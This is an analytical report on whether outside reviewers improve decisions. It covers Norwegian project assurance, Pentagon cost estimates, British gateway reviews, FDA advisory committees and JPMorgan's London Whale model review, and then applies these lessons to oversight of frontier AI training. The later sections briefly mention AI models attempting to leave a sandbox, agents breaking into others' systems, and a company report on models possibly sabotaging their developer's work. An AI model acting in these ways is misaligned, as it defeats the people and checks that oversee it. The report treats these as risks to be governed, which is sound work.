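The experiments on dissent lasted a few hours and used problems with known answers. Governments have reviewed real projects for decades, and researchers can compare those projects' cost forecasts with their final costs. Norway, the US Defense Department and the British government have people outside a project check it before the state commits large sums.

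A review improves a decision if the decision-maker chooses better with it than without it, and the improvement is large enough to justify the expense and delay. Nobody can observe the same decision both with and without a review, so researchers have to compare groups of projects.

### What a review is worth

A simple model sets out what a researcher would need to know:

Net benefit per project = h[p·d·(L − C) − (1 − p)·f·C] − K

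| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that a project is dangerous | 0.05 |
| d | Chance that reviewers flag a dangerous project | 0.6 |
| f | Chance that reviewers flag a safe project | 0.2 |
| h | Heed rate | 0.5 or 0.1 |
| L | Loss avoided by acting on a correct warning | 1,000 |
| C | Cost of the delay when the decision-maker acts on a warning | 20 |
| K | Cost of the review | 3 |

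Out of 100 projects, five are dangerous, and reviewers flag three of them. They also flag 19 of the 95 safe ones. Acting on a correct warning saves 980 (the avoided loss of 1,000 minus 20 for the delay), and acting on a false one loses 20. If the decision-maker acted on all 22 warnings, the gain would be 3 × 980 − 19 × 20 = 2,560, or 25.6 per project before paying for the review.

If the decision-maker acts on half of the reviewers' warnings (a heed rate of 0.5), the net benefit is 12.8 − 3 = 9.8 per project. At a heed rate of 0.1, it is 2.56 − 3 = −0.44, so review costs more than it is worth even though the reviewers are just as skilled. Review breaks even at a heed rate of about 0.12.

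Only three of the 22 warnings are correct. A decision-maker who sees about six false alarms for each real one may well stop heeding the warnings, even though heeding all of them would produce a large net benefit. The result also depends on how common and how severe the danger is. If only one project in 100 is dangerous, the review loses money even when the decision-maker heeds every warning. But if the loss from a dangerous project is also ten times larger, the net benefit at a heed rate of 0.5 rises to about 25.

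The model uses one heed rate for correct and false warnings, but a manager may accept warnings that are easy to satisfy and reject those that threaten the project. If the decision-maker acted on half the false warnings but only a tenth of the correct ones, the net benefit would be −1.96. The formula also leaves out changes the project team makes because it expects a review, which turned out to be important in Norway.

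### Why researchers study costs

With the illustrative values and a heed rate of 0.5, review would cut the share of projects that end in disaster from 5% to 3.5%. A researcher would need about 2,800 reviewed projects and 2,800 unreviewed ones to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference with the usual statistical test. Norway's scheme had about 150 completed projects after more than two decades. Because every finished project has a cost, researchers mostly study costs instead.

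Ideally, a government would choose at random which projects to review. Norway instead reviews all projects above a certain size, and the American and British schemes also concentrate on the largest or riskiest. This leaves comparisons between periods, sizes of project or countries, and several things can imitate a benefit from review:

- Padded budgets: a team that asks for more money is less likely to overspend, even if the project costs the same.
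- Selection: reviewed projects may differ from the others to begin with, and cancelled projects drop out of the averages.
- Reset baselines: a project that gets a new official budget halfway through starts again with no overrun.
- Economic conditions: the price of labour and materials can change after the forecast. In the projects that Oglend, Osmundsen and Lorentzen studied, unexpected changes in economic activity were the pivotal factor in overruns.

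### Norway's two outside reviews

Norway introduced its scheme after a series of cost overruns on public projects in the 1980s and 1990s. A government working group examined 11 projects and found overruns in eight (Odeck, Welde and Volden, 2015, *The Impact of External Quality Assurance of Costs Estimates on Cost Overruns*). Since 2000, outside consultants have had to check the costs and management plan of each large state project before Parliament funds it. In 2005 the government added an earlier review, before the cabinet chooses a concept, such as building a bridge, building a tunnel or keeping the existing ferry.

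The requirement now applies to projects above 1 billion kroner, or 300 million for computing projects, according to *The Norwegian state project model* (Hanssen 2025), a presentation by a Finance Ministry official. Oil investments and state-owned companies are exempt, though some of those companies have similar rules. The ministry has a framework agreement with seven groups of consultants, and nobody who has already worked on a project may review it. The agency that wants the project therefore cannot choose a friendly reviewer. But the consultants' advice is not binding on the cabinet or Parliament.

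At the funding stage, the consultants make their own probabilistic estimate of the cost. The project has a 50% chance of staying within the P50 figure and an 85% chance of staying within the P85. Parliament normally approves a budget slightly below the P85. The agency has to work to a lower target, usually the P50, and needs its ministry's consent to go above it, which makes it harder for the agency to spend the reserve.

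The reviews are cheap. Welde (2025), in *In search of success*, puts the average cost at €0.27 million for the concept review and €0.23 million for the funding review, together less than 0.2% of the cost of a project. They take an average of 290 and 195 days respectively, although other planning often continues in the meantime. In the model, K is therefore tiny, and the delay could be the larger expense.

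### Fewer overruns, larger budgets

Odeck and colleagues compared final costs with approved budgets for large Norwegian road projects from before and after the funding review began. They also looked at smaller projects to check whether costs had improved in general.

| Estimated cost in kroner | Average result before 2000 | Average result from 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 500 million (subject to review from 2000) | 13% over budget (18 projects) | 11% under budget (22) |
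| All above 100 million | 9.4% over (47) | 3.8% under (51) |
| 50–100 million | 6.6% over (35) | 7.4% over (31) |
| Below 50 million | 10.9% over (578) | 11.4% over (304) |

The share of the largest projects that went over budget fell from 72% to 27%. The comparison with smaller projects is the best reason to think that review contributed to the drop, since a slack construction market or better estimating in general would probably have helped the smaller projects too.

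However, the improvement among projects above 100 million kroner extended to some that were too small for review. Odeck and colleagues regard this as a spillover, because the agency uses similar methods to estimate all its larger projects. Another possible explanation is a reorganisation of the road authority, which Odeck's earlier research suggested had improved its handling of larger projects. The reviewed projects also had budgets about 69% higher on average than the earlier projects and final costs about 27% higher, so the two groups weren't quite alike.

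The study concludes that the road authority responded to review by inflating its estimates. The average underrun of 11% does not by itself show this, because a P85 budget should leave money over in most projects. The results had a standard deviation of 17 percentage points. If they followed a bell curve, a correctly set P85 budget would have produced an average underrun of about 18%, and only 15% of projects would have gone over budget. Under that assumption, the budgets were, if anything, slightly too small.

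Final costs were on average 3% below the consultants' estimates and 11% below the authority's. With so few projects, this difference is significant only at the 10% level. The consultants' closer estimates also may not have been better, because an estimate meant to include a reserve should be higher than the typical final cost.

The larger budgets account for much of the fall in overruns, whether they were padded or merely realistic. *Governance regimes for large transport infrastructure investment projects*, a comparison of Norway and Sweden, concludes that the Norwegian system avoids cost escalation largely by anticipating it and raising budgets. A realistic budget doesn't make a road cheaper, but it is still worth having because Parliament can compare the road with other uses of the money.

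The same projects can count as overspent or underspent, depending on which figure their final cost is compared with. The Concept Research Programme (2025), a university group that studies the scheme, reports that final costs were on average 4.4% above the P50 target and 4.8% below the approved budget.

Later figures are decent but getting worse. *Avoiding Cost Overrun Through Stochastic Cost Estimation and External Quality Assurance* (2022) found that about 25% of 96 government projects went over budget. Volden (2025), in *Nytt fra Concept-programmet*, describes a larger set of 111 projects, of which 27% went over budget, though the average result was 5% under budget. About half the projects finished late. Some recent projects have gone far over budget, and Welde lists overruns of 41% on the Viking Age Museum and 84% on a life science building.

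The approved budget also comes late in a project's life. Hanssen acknowledges that costs often grow between the choice of concept and the vote in Parliament, and this growth doesn't count as an overrun. In 2017 the ministry tightened the rules for this period. The P50 from the concept review became a target for measuring later growth, planners had to log their changes, and large changes had to go back to the cabinet. These rules seem a good precaution for any review unit, since a team that can revise its forecast just before the final review will look accurate.

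Much of the Norwegian evidence comes from people close to the scheme. Welde and Volden both work for Concept, which financed the 2015 study, and Volden describes its job as helping the scheme succeed while asking critical questions. They have published many unflattering results, which counts in their favour. Still, an evaluation by a group with no part in the scheme would be welcome.

### Whether Norway chose different projects

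A review of concepts could do more good than a review of costs, because it might stop a bad project. Jordal, Samset and Whist (2018), in *Statlige KS-prosjekter som har stoppet opp*, traced 104 projects that had been through the concept review by September 2018. They expected about 80% to go ahead, many in an improved form. The rest had stalled because their sponsors withdrew them, a ministry shelved them or the cabinet rejected them.

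Projects were most often stopped because of doubts about the need for them or their expected benefits. The clearest example is the proposal to hold the Olympics in Tromsø, which its sponsors withdrew when it proved much more expensive and uncertain than they had assumed. Other cases are harder to interpret. Some projects were waiting for money, and the cabinet rejected a new university campus in Trondheim but later approved it. Jordal and colleagues call their work a mapping, not an evaluation, but they conclude that the scheme leads to considerable improvements.

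In a newer count of 128 projects that had been through the concept stage, Hanssen lists 71 as rejected or on hold and 57 as proceeding. The 24 additional projects can't explain the increase in stopped projects, since even if all 24 had stopped, the number stopped would be about 45. Either many of the earlier projects have stalled since 2018, or the two counts classify them differently.

Neither figure is a heed rate, meaning the share of recommendations that the government followed. A cabinet may reject a project that the consultants liked, or shelve one for lack of money, and both would count as stopped projects. Calculating a heed rate would require comparing each recommendation with the decision that followed. Norway would be a good place to try this because the government generally publishes the consultants' reports.

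Governments may not follow reviewers' advice very often when a project is popular. The comparison with Sweden cites research in which neither costs nor benefits seemed to influence which roads Norway chose. In Sweden, which has no formal outside review, the ratio of benefits to costs had more influence, particularly on civil servants. Politicians in both countries have found ways to promote favoured projects outside the normal process, though in Norway these projects must still be reviewed.

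Volden studied 360 projects and reports that the average economic return on Norwegian roads has fallen, especially since 2000. The main causes were smaller savings in travel time and rising construction costs, and a country that builds its most useful roads first should expect returns to fall. The decline therefore doesn't show that the reviews made choices worse, but the reviews didn't prevent Norway from building many roads whose costs exceeded their measured benefits. Welde quotes an unnamed decision-maker who says that the scheme at least makes it clear when a political choice is professionally wrong.

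Jordal and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that agencies now take more care over the quality of their proposals because they know a review is coming. If so, some of the scheme's benefit comes before the review, and a low share of heeded warnings could understate what the reviewers achieve.

### Independent cost estimates for American weapons

The US Defense Department has long had its own analysts estimate the cost of major weapons separately from the military service that wants them. The Weapon Systems Acquisition Reform Act of 2009 strengthened this work by creating a Senate-confirmed director of cost assessment and program evaluation. The official who decides whether a weapon enters full development can compare the service's estimate with one from analysts who have no stake in the programme.

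David McNicol, an economist at the non-profit Institute for Defense Analyses, has studied whether changes in the department's policies affected the results. He was a deputy director of the department's programme analysis office from 1988 to 2002. *Acquisition Policy, Cost Growth, and Cancellations of Major Defense Acquisition Programs* (McNicol, 2018) covers the fiscal years 1964 to 2009 and counts the costs of both developing and buying a weapon.

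He also considers whether money was plentiful or scarce when a programme began. A service competing for scarce funds has a strong reason to promise a low price, so if a reform is introduced just as budgets rise, a simple before-and-after comparison could credit the reform with better estimates that were due to the larger budgets.

McNicol, Tate and colleagues (2016) found in *Further Evidence on the Effect of Acquisition Policy and Process* that average growth in unit costs was significantly higher in 1965–69 and 2004–09 than at other times. The earlier period ended when David Packard, the deputy defence secretary, introduced reforms that made senior officials review programmes at set points. That is consistent with oversight having helped. But the department set up its independent cost group within a few years of those reforms, so comparing periods can't separate the effect of the group's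 estimates from that of the reviews.

Congress passed the 2009 law after some unusually bad years, and costs might have returned to their normal pattern without it. McNicol's data stop in the year the law passed, so they can't show whether the stronger estimates improved anything.

Unit costs can also mislead because they rise when the department buys fewer aircraft. Suppose a fighter costs $10 billion to develop and $50 million for each aircraft built. If the department buys 1,000, each costs $60 million including its share of development. If it cuts the order to 500, each costs $70 million, or 17% more, even though the original estimates of development and production costs were exactly right. A fair test of cost estimates has to allow for changes in the number bought.

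Oversight might also have worked by cancelling bad programmes. The Institute for Defense Analyses' *Evidence on the Effect of DoD Acquisition Policy and Process*, which McNicol wrote with two colleagues, examined cancellations both by when programmes entered development and by when the cancellations occurred. Most policy changes had no significant association with either measure. This makes it less likely that any improvement in average costs came from cancelling the worst programmes, but it also gives little support to the idea that tougher reviews would stop more of them.

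The longer record of defense programs is not encouraging. McNicol, in *Root Causes of Cost Growth in Major Defense Acquisition Programs*, considers the belief that cost growth has continued through half a century of policy changes well justified, and finds its persistence puzzling. His comparisons test whole sets of policies, so independent estimates may have helped even if other changes hid their effect. A more direct test would compare the independent estimate and the service's own estimate with each weapon's final cost, and record which estimate the department used in its budget. This would show how accurate the analysts were and, separately, whether the department accepted their estimates.

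### Assurance reviews in Britain

British departments use gateway reviews, in which people from outside the project examine it at set points and recommend changes. The National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, has followed the review system since before the system had a central authority. Its evidence, unlike that of the Norwegian and American studies, mostly concerns how well the review process runs.

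The National Audit Office's *Assurance for high risk projects* (2010) found that gateway and other independent reviews had significantly improved the controls around risky projects but lacked a clear and enforceable mandate. The auditors wanted a system that departments couldn't opt out of, that required better evidence, and that led to further intervention where necessary. In the model's terms, Britain's reviewers could probably find problems, but the country had not secured a high heed rate.

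In 2011 the government launched the Major Projects Authority to run the system centrally. The National Audit Office's *Assurance for major projects* (2012) counted 172 reviews that the authority arranged and managed in 2011–12, for a portfolio that cost £14.6 billion that year. The auditors said the changes had produced some significant results, but that the system was not yet "built to last". The number of reviews doesn't show how many projects changed course, or whether the changes improved them.

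The National Audit Office's *Projects leaving the Government Major Projects Portfolio*, published in 2018, found that monitoring had improved but that the government needed to be more open about the benefits projects delivered. The portfolio then contained 133 projects, with budgets of £420 billion and planned benefits of more than £650 billion. Without reliable records of what finished projects achieved, nobody can tell whether the reviews helped to choose or improve them.

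By March 2024 the portfolio had grown to 227 projects, according to the National Audit Office's *Lessons learned* (2025). Averages from different years are hard to compare after such a large change, because the newer projects may be easier or harder than the older ones. Comparing the portfolio with ordinary projects would be even less reliable, because the government chooses projects for it that are large, innovative and risky. Reviewed projects could therefore do worse than unreviewed ones even if every review helped.

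Padded budgets and resets could have the opposite effect, making a project look healthier when it has not become cheaper or quicker. If a department adds £2 billion to a project's budget and two years to its timetable, reviewers may reasonably become more confident that it will meet its targets. To distinguish this from real improvement, the authority would have to report progress against both the original and current plans, and note any change in prices across the economy.

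The National Infrastructure and Service Transformation Authority is now in charge, combining the functions of the Infrastructure and Projects Authority and the National Infrastructure Commission. In 2025, fifteen years after the complaint about the missing mandate, the auditors asked it and the Treasury to improve how projects are approved at gateways, so that the government could be confident a project was affordable, feasible and good value before giving it the final go-ahead.

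### From budgets to catastrophes

Cost control is an imperfect stand-in for avoiding rare catastrophes. Norwegian consultants can compare a planned road with hundreds of finished ones, and they learn within a few years how accurate their estimate was. The reviewers of a frontier training project may have to assess a capability that no earlier model had, and serious failures are too rare to give them the same feedback.

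Cost and safety mistakes also have different consequences. Parliament can find the money when a museum goes 41% over budget, and a well-chosen reserve covers most smaller errors. A company can't hold a reserve against agents that break into other people's systems. Average performance, though a reasonable way to judge a cost reviewer, is therefore a poor way to judge a safety reviewer. In the model, all the gain comes from three projects in 100, and a unit could make the other 97 run more smoothly while missing those three.

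An AI company can avoid breaching its risk limit by setting a higher one, just as an agency can avoid overruns by padding its budget. In both cases the record of compliance improves although the project hasn't changed. A padded budget mostly wastes public money, but an inflated risk limit permits more danger.

The Norwegian methods of measurement apply to AI projects better than the Norwegian results do. An AI company could compare forecasts from its review unit and its project team with what happens, as Odeck and colleagues did with estimates from the consultants and the road authority. Attempts to leave a sandbox and slow replies to alerts probably happen often enough for this comparison to show within months whether the reviewers know more than the team.

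In 2011 Norway's government raised the threshold for review from 500 million to 750 million kroner, so projects between those figures needed a review before the change but not after it. Researchers could estimate the effect of the review itself by comparing these projects with slightly larger ones that needed a review throughout. A company that required review only above a certain amount of computation could similarly compare training runs just above and just below its threshold, provided that teams didn't shrink their runs to avoid review.

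## What happens when reviewers are overruled or weakened?

Nobody seems to have counted how often Norway's cabinet follows its reviewers' advice, but researchers have counted how often the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) follows its outside advisers. Before deciding on a drug, the FDA can ask a committee of outside experts for advice. Most members are doctors and scientists, and a few represent patients, consumers or industry. The committee usually meets in public and votes, but the FDA doesn't have to follow its advice.

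### How often the FDA departs from its committees

*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang et al., 2019) examined 376 meetings from 2008 to 2015 at which a committee voted. The FDA's final action differed from the committee's recommendation in 22% of cases, and in three quarters of those the agency was more restrictive than its advisers. The agency disagreed more often when the committee was divided, which is reasonable because a narrow vote offers less guidance.

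A later study found closer agreement. Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023) reported in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* that the FDA's actions matched 262 of 298 drug committee votes (88%) from 2010 to 2021. When the FDA disagreed with its advisers, it had usually approved something they opposed, the reverse of the earlier finding.

The results probably differ mainly because Zhang and colleagues followed each case for a year, whereas Daval and colleagues followed theirs until November 2022. The second study also gives one-year figures for new drugs, and the direction of its result changes between those figures and the later ones.

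| When counted | Not approved despite a positive vote | Approved despite a negative vote |
|---|---|---|
| One year after the vote | 22 of 149 | 8 of 66 |
| November 2022 (without eight votes that later votes replaced) | 5 of 147 | 20 of 60 |

After one year, the FDA had been more cautious than the committee in 22 of 30 disagreements (73%), close to the earlier study's figure, but by November 2022 it had been more permissive in 20 of 25. Among drugs that the FDA approved after a negative vote, the median wait was 700 days, long enough for a company to produce new evidence. Approving a drug on new evidence two years later isn't really overruling the committee, although the FDA seldom asked it to look at that evidence. Anyone calculating a review unit's heed rate should therefore fix the follow-up period in advance and record whether the evidence changed.

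Close agreement between the FDA and its advisory committees doesn't prove that the committees influenced the agency. Daval and colleagues suggest that advisers may persuade the FDA, predict what it was going to do anyway, or sit on a committee that it organised to favour its preferred answer. The FDA also chooses when to ask for advice, so its record of following advice can stay excellent even if it stops asking. It held 50 drug committee meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021, and the share of newly approved drugs that had gone before a committee fell from over half in 2010 to 6% in 2021.

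### The committees in 2025 and 2026

The FDA went against three of seven advisory committee votes in 2025, compared with 16% of votes from 2020 to 2024, according to figures from the investment bank Jefferies in BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. It approved two drugs after negative votes and rejected one after a positive vote. Seven votes are too few to establish a trend, because even if the true rate had stayed at 16%, the FDA would go against three or more votes in about 9% of years with seven votes.

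Changes to the committees themselves are better evidence that their role was shrinking. In April 2025 the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, limited the participation of drug company employees to reduce conflicts of interest. An insider told BioSpace that a hiring freeze then kept the agency from recruiting temporary members with the right expertise for a cancer meeting in May. In September the head of the FDA's drug centre, George Tidmarsh, said that committees on individual drugs were redundant and took a tremendous amount of work. He later appeared to retreat from this, and he resigned in November. Still, no committee considered a drug application between July 2025 and 30 April 2026.

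An agency that chooses sympathetic advisers doesn't need to overrule them. The FDA tried using experts picked for each topic on panels about antidepressants in pregnancy and hormone treatment for menopause, which critics called one-sided. An interviewee in Harvard Gazette's *Just who gets a say at FDA public drug approval hearings* (2025) saw apparent "intellectual conflicts of interest" on topics that the administration cared about. In July 2026 another panel narrowly recommended broader use of four peptides despite a lack of substantive evidence (Fidler, 2026, *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*). FDA staff had raised concerns about conflicts of interest the week before, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*.

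When committees on individual drugs returned, the FDA's leaders followed their advice selectively. On 30 April 2026 advisers voted 6–3 against AstraZeneca's breast cancer drug camizestrant, but the agency approved it later that year. In July a committee voted 10–3 for Replimune's treatment for advanced melanoma, which the FDA had already rejected twice. The agency's reviewers wanted to reject it a third time, but a senior official overruled them, citing the committee's advice as one reason, according to BioSpace's *Replimune’s melanoma drug would have been rejected again*.

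Each approval may have been right, but together they show that a decision-maker with two sources of expert advice can often find one that supports the decision. An AI company with an internal safety group and several outside assessors could do the same. The record of a decision should therefore include every recommendation the decision-maker received.

### Eteplirsen

The best-documented dispute at the FDA concerns eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. Boys with this inherited disease produce almost no dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle cells. They gradually lose the ability to walk and usually die young. Sarepta Therapeutics designed eteplirsen to help about 13% of patients produce a shortened form of the protein.

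Sarepta wanted accelerated approval, which the FDA can grant when a drug changes a laboratory measure in a way that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients. The company must then run further trials to confirm the benefit. Both sides in the dispute accepted that dystrophin was a suitable measure and that the drug raised it, but they disagreed about whether the increase was large enough.

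The best data came from 12 boys whose muscle samples Sarepta compared before treatment and after 48 weeks. Their dystrophin rose by an average of 0.22% to 0.32% of the normal level, depending on how analysts handled values too small to measure. Only one boy gained more than 1%. *Agency Scientific Dispute* (Unger, 2016) reports that the review team unanimously opposed approval, as did the FDA's statisticians and pharmacologists. Ellis Unger, who ran the office responsible for the decision, saw no link between such a small rise and any benefit. The outside committee had voted 7–6 against accelerated approval in April 2016, before these data were available.

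Janet Woodcock, the director of the FDA's drug centre, overruled the reviewers in July. She argued that studies linking dystrophin to patients' health were too unreliable to support a minimum level, and that small amounts of the protein probably mattered a great deal. She also thought her staff were too cautious about rare diseases, and that accelerated approval made no sense if the FDA used it only for "sure bet" drugs.

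Unger appealed. *Scientific Dispute Resolution Appeal regarding Eteplirsen* (Borio, 2016), which reports the investigation that followed, gives an unusually detailed account of how a leader can overrule experts before they have finished their work. Woodcock acknowledged that she had been leaning towards approval since 2014. On 4 May 2016 she told the review team that she intended to approve the drug, before she had seen even their draft reviews. When she circulated her own reasoning in July, some of it was new to the team, but almost nobody challenged it. One reviewer who knew the scientific literature she cited very well kept quiet because Woodcock's mind seemed made up.

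The appeal board could examine only whether the process had been fair. It concluded that Unger had been able to make his case, partly through his own perseverance, and that Woodcock had considered the relevant evidence. But the board feared that her early involvement had chilled debate among the staff. It also noticed a gap in the rules, which would normally have sent the dispute to a panel that advised Woodcock. Both she and Unger thought this pointless, so his scientific objection never received a formal review. Only Woodcock had weighed it, and she had decided in her own favour. The board urged the commissioner, Robert Califf, to examine the science himself or appoint a panel to do it. Luciana Borio, the acting chief scientist who chaired the board, added her own opinion that the data were inadequate.

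Califf deferred to Woodcock's judgement and authority in September, according to Pink Sheet's *Exondys Approval*, and the FDA approved the drug. He found that she had neither departed from her responsibilities nor given in to pressure, BioPharma Dive reported. He also addressed a concern about Sarepta's finances, which had no bearing on whether the drug worked. Woodcock had told the appeal board that the company "needed to be capitalized" and might otherwise be unable to continue its research.

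Sarepta was late in carrying out the eteplirsen trial that was supposed to settle the matter. Pink Sheet's *With Sarepta’s Vyondys, US FDA Staff Saw Opportunity To Right Perceived Wrongs* reports that an FDA official drew attention to this delay when the agency later approved golodirsen, a similar Sarepta drug. In November 2025 Sarepta announced that a trial of golodirsen and another related drug had missed its main goal. This result counts somewhat against Woodcock's theory about small increases in dystrophin, but it doesn't show whether eteplirsen itself works.

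Even a clear result would not show whether Woodcock decided well in 2016. Suppose a regulator grants accelerated approval to ten drugs, each with a 60% chance of working. About four will fail even if all ten approvals were sensible. Her decision should be judged by whether approval was a reasonable chance to take given the evidence at the time, and whether she was still open to persuasion. The published file counts against her on the second point, because it shows that she announced her conclusion before reading the reviews.

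### Aducanumab

The FDA changed the question it was considering about the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after its advisers had answered the original one. Biogen stopped two large trials of the drug in March 2019, when an interim analysis suggested they would fail. The fuller data showed a small benefit at the high dose in one trial and none in the other. The favourable trial impressed the FDA's clinical reviewers, but its statistical reviewer argued that the two trials conflicted and did not establish a benefit.

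The committee agreed with the statistician in November 2020, when 10 of its 11 members voted against the drug, and several resigned after the FDA approved it the following June, according to the Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Only 6 Percent of Novel Drug Approvals in 2021 Involved Advisory Committee*. One who resigned, Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard Medical School, called it perhaps the worst approval decision he could remember. He later helped count how often the FDA follows its committees.

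The FDA had asked the committee whether the trials showed that the drug slowed patients' decline. It then granted accelerated approval because the drug removed amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. The committee had not voted on whether removing amyloid was likely to help. A company could also switch its grounds for approval after a review. It could ask the review unit whether a model is trustworthy, be told that it isn't, and then approve the training run because the sandbox is strong. The argument about the sandbox may be good, but the unit needs to review it too.

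Biogen announced in January 2024 that it would stop selling aducanumab and end the trial meant to confirm its benefit, so the trial will never show whether the drug helps patients. Lecanemab, another drug that removes amyloid, modestly slowed patients' decline in a large trial. The FDA's theory about amyloid therefore looks better supported than it did in 2021, but the case for aducanumab itself is no stronger. The later evidence also doesn't make up for the committee never having had the chance to assess the theory.

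### A risk model at JPMorgan

A leader at the FDA overruled reviewers who had said no, but at JPMorgan in 2012 the reviewers themselves gave approval despite seeing problems. Traders in the London office of the bank's Chief Investment Office had built up such large positions in credit derivatives that others in the market nicknamed one trader the London Whale. The bank lost at least $6.2 billion on the positions.

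The office measured its risk partly by value at risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on a bad day. In January 2012 the figure exceeded its limit. The office was already working on a new model that would produce a lower figure, but the bank's Model Review Group had to approve the model.

JPMorgan's own task force reported in January 2013 that the office had pressed for a quick approval. It found some evidence that this pressure made the reviewers hurry and become more willing to overlook flaws. The reviewers had noticed that staff ran the model by copying figures between spreadsheets by hand, which invited mistakes. They still approved it at the end of January 2012, after little testing against past results, on the understanding that the office would automate the calculation. They had no good reason to think the office could do so in time, and nobody checked whether it had.

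The new model roughly halved the office's reported risk. It later emerged that one formula divided by the sum of two rates instead of their average. The sum is twice the average, so the mistake probably halved the estimated volatility. The bank went back to the old model in May.

The faulty model was one of several failures. Senate investigators found that the office had breached its main risk limits more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012. Managers ignored warnings like these, so they might also have ignored a correct figure from the model.

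American bank supervisors had already described what such a review requires. In guidance issued in April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency asked banks to subject their models to "effective challenge". They meant critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. According to the guidance, this depends on three things:

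- Incentives: reviewers should be separate from the model's developers, and their pay and the bank's culture should reward good criticism.
- Competence: they need enough technical knowledge to criticise the model.
- Influence: they need the authority and the support of senior managers to make others act on what they find.

JPMorgan's reviewers were competent enough to notice the spreadsheets, but they lacked the influence, or the nerve, to make the office wait. The definition is useful for AI companies because it requires review to lead to changes, so a unit that writes excellent criticism but never changes a training run would not meet it.

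The condition attached to the approval would also have worked better if the office had been required to meet it first. The reviewers could have kept the old model in use until the office showed them the automated version. The equivalent for a training run is to restart only after a successful drill, rather than on a promise to hold one, as the decision-maker required in the model decision record.

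### Cutting the Pentagon's testing office

A government or company can also weaken its reviewers without rejecting any of their advice. Congress created the Pentagon's office for operational testing in 1983 because it didn't trust the armed services to judge their own weapons. The services run the tests, while the office approves the test plans for major weapons and reports on the results to the defence secretary and Congress. A major weapon normally can't enter full production until the office has reported on whether it works in realistic conditions.

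In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 people to 46 and give up its contractors. He said an internal review had found that some of its work was redundant, inessential and not required by law, and slowed the supply of weapons. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, objected that such a small staff might be unable to oversee critical programmes properly.

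Some of the work may well have been redundant, since the services have their own testing organisations. But Congress wanted a second opinion because those organisations belong to the services that want the weapons. The order also left the office's legal duties in place, so it still has to report on each major weapon, with about half the staff and without the contractors who did much of the analysis.

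In the net-benefit model for public projects, overruling reviewers lowers the heed rate, whereas cutting their staff lowers the chance that they notice a dangerous project. The damage from staff cuts is harder to see because there is no record of the dissents that analysts had no time to write. An understaffed office issues fewer warnings, and its heed rate may even rise if it issues only the easy ones.

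Cuts elsewhere may have similar effects, leaving the procedure unchanged on paper but the reviewers less able to use it. The FDA still had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026 after losing much of its staff the year before (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team but kept the advisory group that had relied on it. It also dismissed three safety employees, which may have made others less willing to speak.

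### When leaders should overrule experts

Some of these leaders had a reasonable case. Woodcock told the eteplirsen committee that regulators work hard to avoid approving a useless drug but give little thought to the mistake of rejecting one that works. That mistake harms patients, who usually have little say in the standards. Reviewers can estimate how likely a drug is to help, but they can't determine from their expertise how much uncertainty a dying patient should have to accept. It seems better to give that choice to a named official whom others can question and replace.

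Experts also make mistakes within their own field. Several advisers reviewing the drug camizestrant wanted evidence that patients lived longer, although both the FDA and AstraZeneca had explained that the trial was too small to show this reliably. McKenzie reports in *First FDA ODAC meeting without Pazdur highlights conceptual challenges with trial* that Harpreet Singh, a former FDA cancer official who attended without a vote, thought some of the panel had become "really fixated" on survival. She would have voted for the drug because it delayed disease progression. Other advisers made the better objection that the trial didn't show whether switching treatment early was preferable to waiting. A leader may be right to discount the demand for survival evidence but still has to answer the objection about when to switch.

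Making every recommendation binding would create another problem, because leaders who could no longer overrule reviewers would have more reason to appoint compliant ones.

This reasoning only partly applies to AI training. People with Duchenne stand to gain from eteplirsen and also bear most of its risks, whereas a company gains from a training run and outsiders may bear much of the harm. Executives at an AI company also have a much more direct interest in continuing than Woodcock had in Sarepta's survival. A sensible rule would let leaders stop a run against their reviewers' advice with few formalities, but require much more of them before they continue a run against that advice.

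### Which protections worked

These disputes are intelligible mainly because the officials put their reasons in writing. Unger's and Woodcock's detailed memos show that they agreed on the measurements and disagreed only on whether a tiny increase in dystrophin implied a probable benefit. The appeal board described Woodcock's rationale on that point as "very limited". The memo on Replimune's drug goes further by acknowledging the remaining uncertainty and naming the trial that should resolve it, with first results due in September 2030. A decision-maker who overrules a review unit could similarly state what evidence would show that the decision was wrong, and when to look for it.

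Unger's appeal did not change Woodcock's decision, but it revealed much of what is known about how she reached it. The board interviewed both sides and let a member of the review team speak anonymously. But it could rule only on procedure, and the commissioner above it deferred to Woodcock. An appeal from a review unit should go to people who haven't taken a position, who can judge the technical question, and who have the power to suspend the decision while they consider it. Companies can appeal too. Sarepta successfully appealed the FDA's refusal to approve golodirsen, again over Unger's objections.

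Publication came too late to affect either approval, but it let others respond. In 2022 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, limited coverage of drugs like aducanumab to patients in clinical trials, unless the FDA had granted full approval. The published criticism probably made that restriction easier to justify. Few outsiders have comparable power over an AI company's training run, so publishing a dissent afterwards would protect the public less than it does in medicine.

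None of these cases shows a protected budget working, though the Pentagon's office shows what can happen without one. The law requires the office to have enough professional staff for its duties but doesn't set a number. A board that wanted to protect a review unit could set a minimum number of technical staff and a minimum share of computing time, and require the board's approval for any cut. It could also ask the unit to state in each report which checks it skipped for lack of staff.

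## Has review changed decisions on frontier AI?

Researchers can compare the FDA's decisions with its committees' votes because both are public. AI companies publish too little for a similar comparison, so the evidence comes from a handful of cases since 2025, most of them involving METR. Outside reviewers in these cases often led a company to change what it wrote about its risks, and sometimes to repair a safeguard. No case clearly shows a review leading a company to stop or change a training run.

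### Anthropic's first sabotage report

In summer 2025 Anthropic assessed whether its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models might sabotage its work or otherwise act on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. Customers were already using both models, so no reviewer could affect their release.

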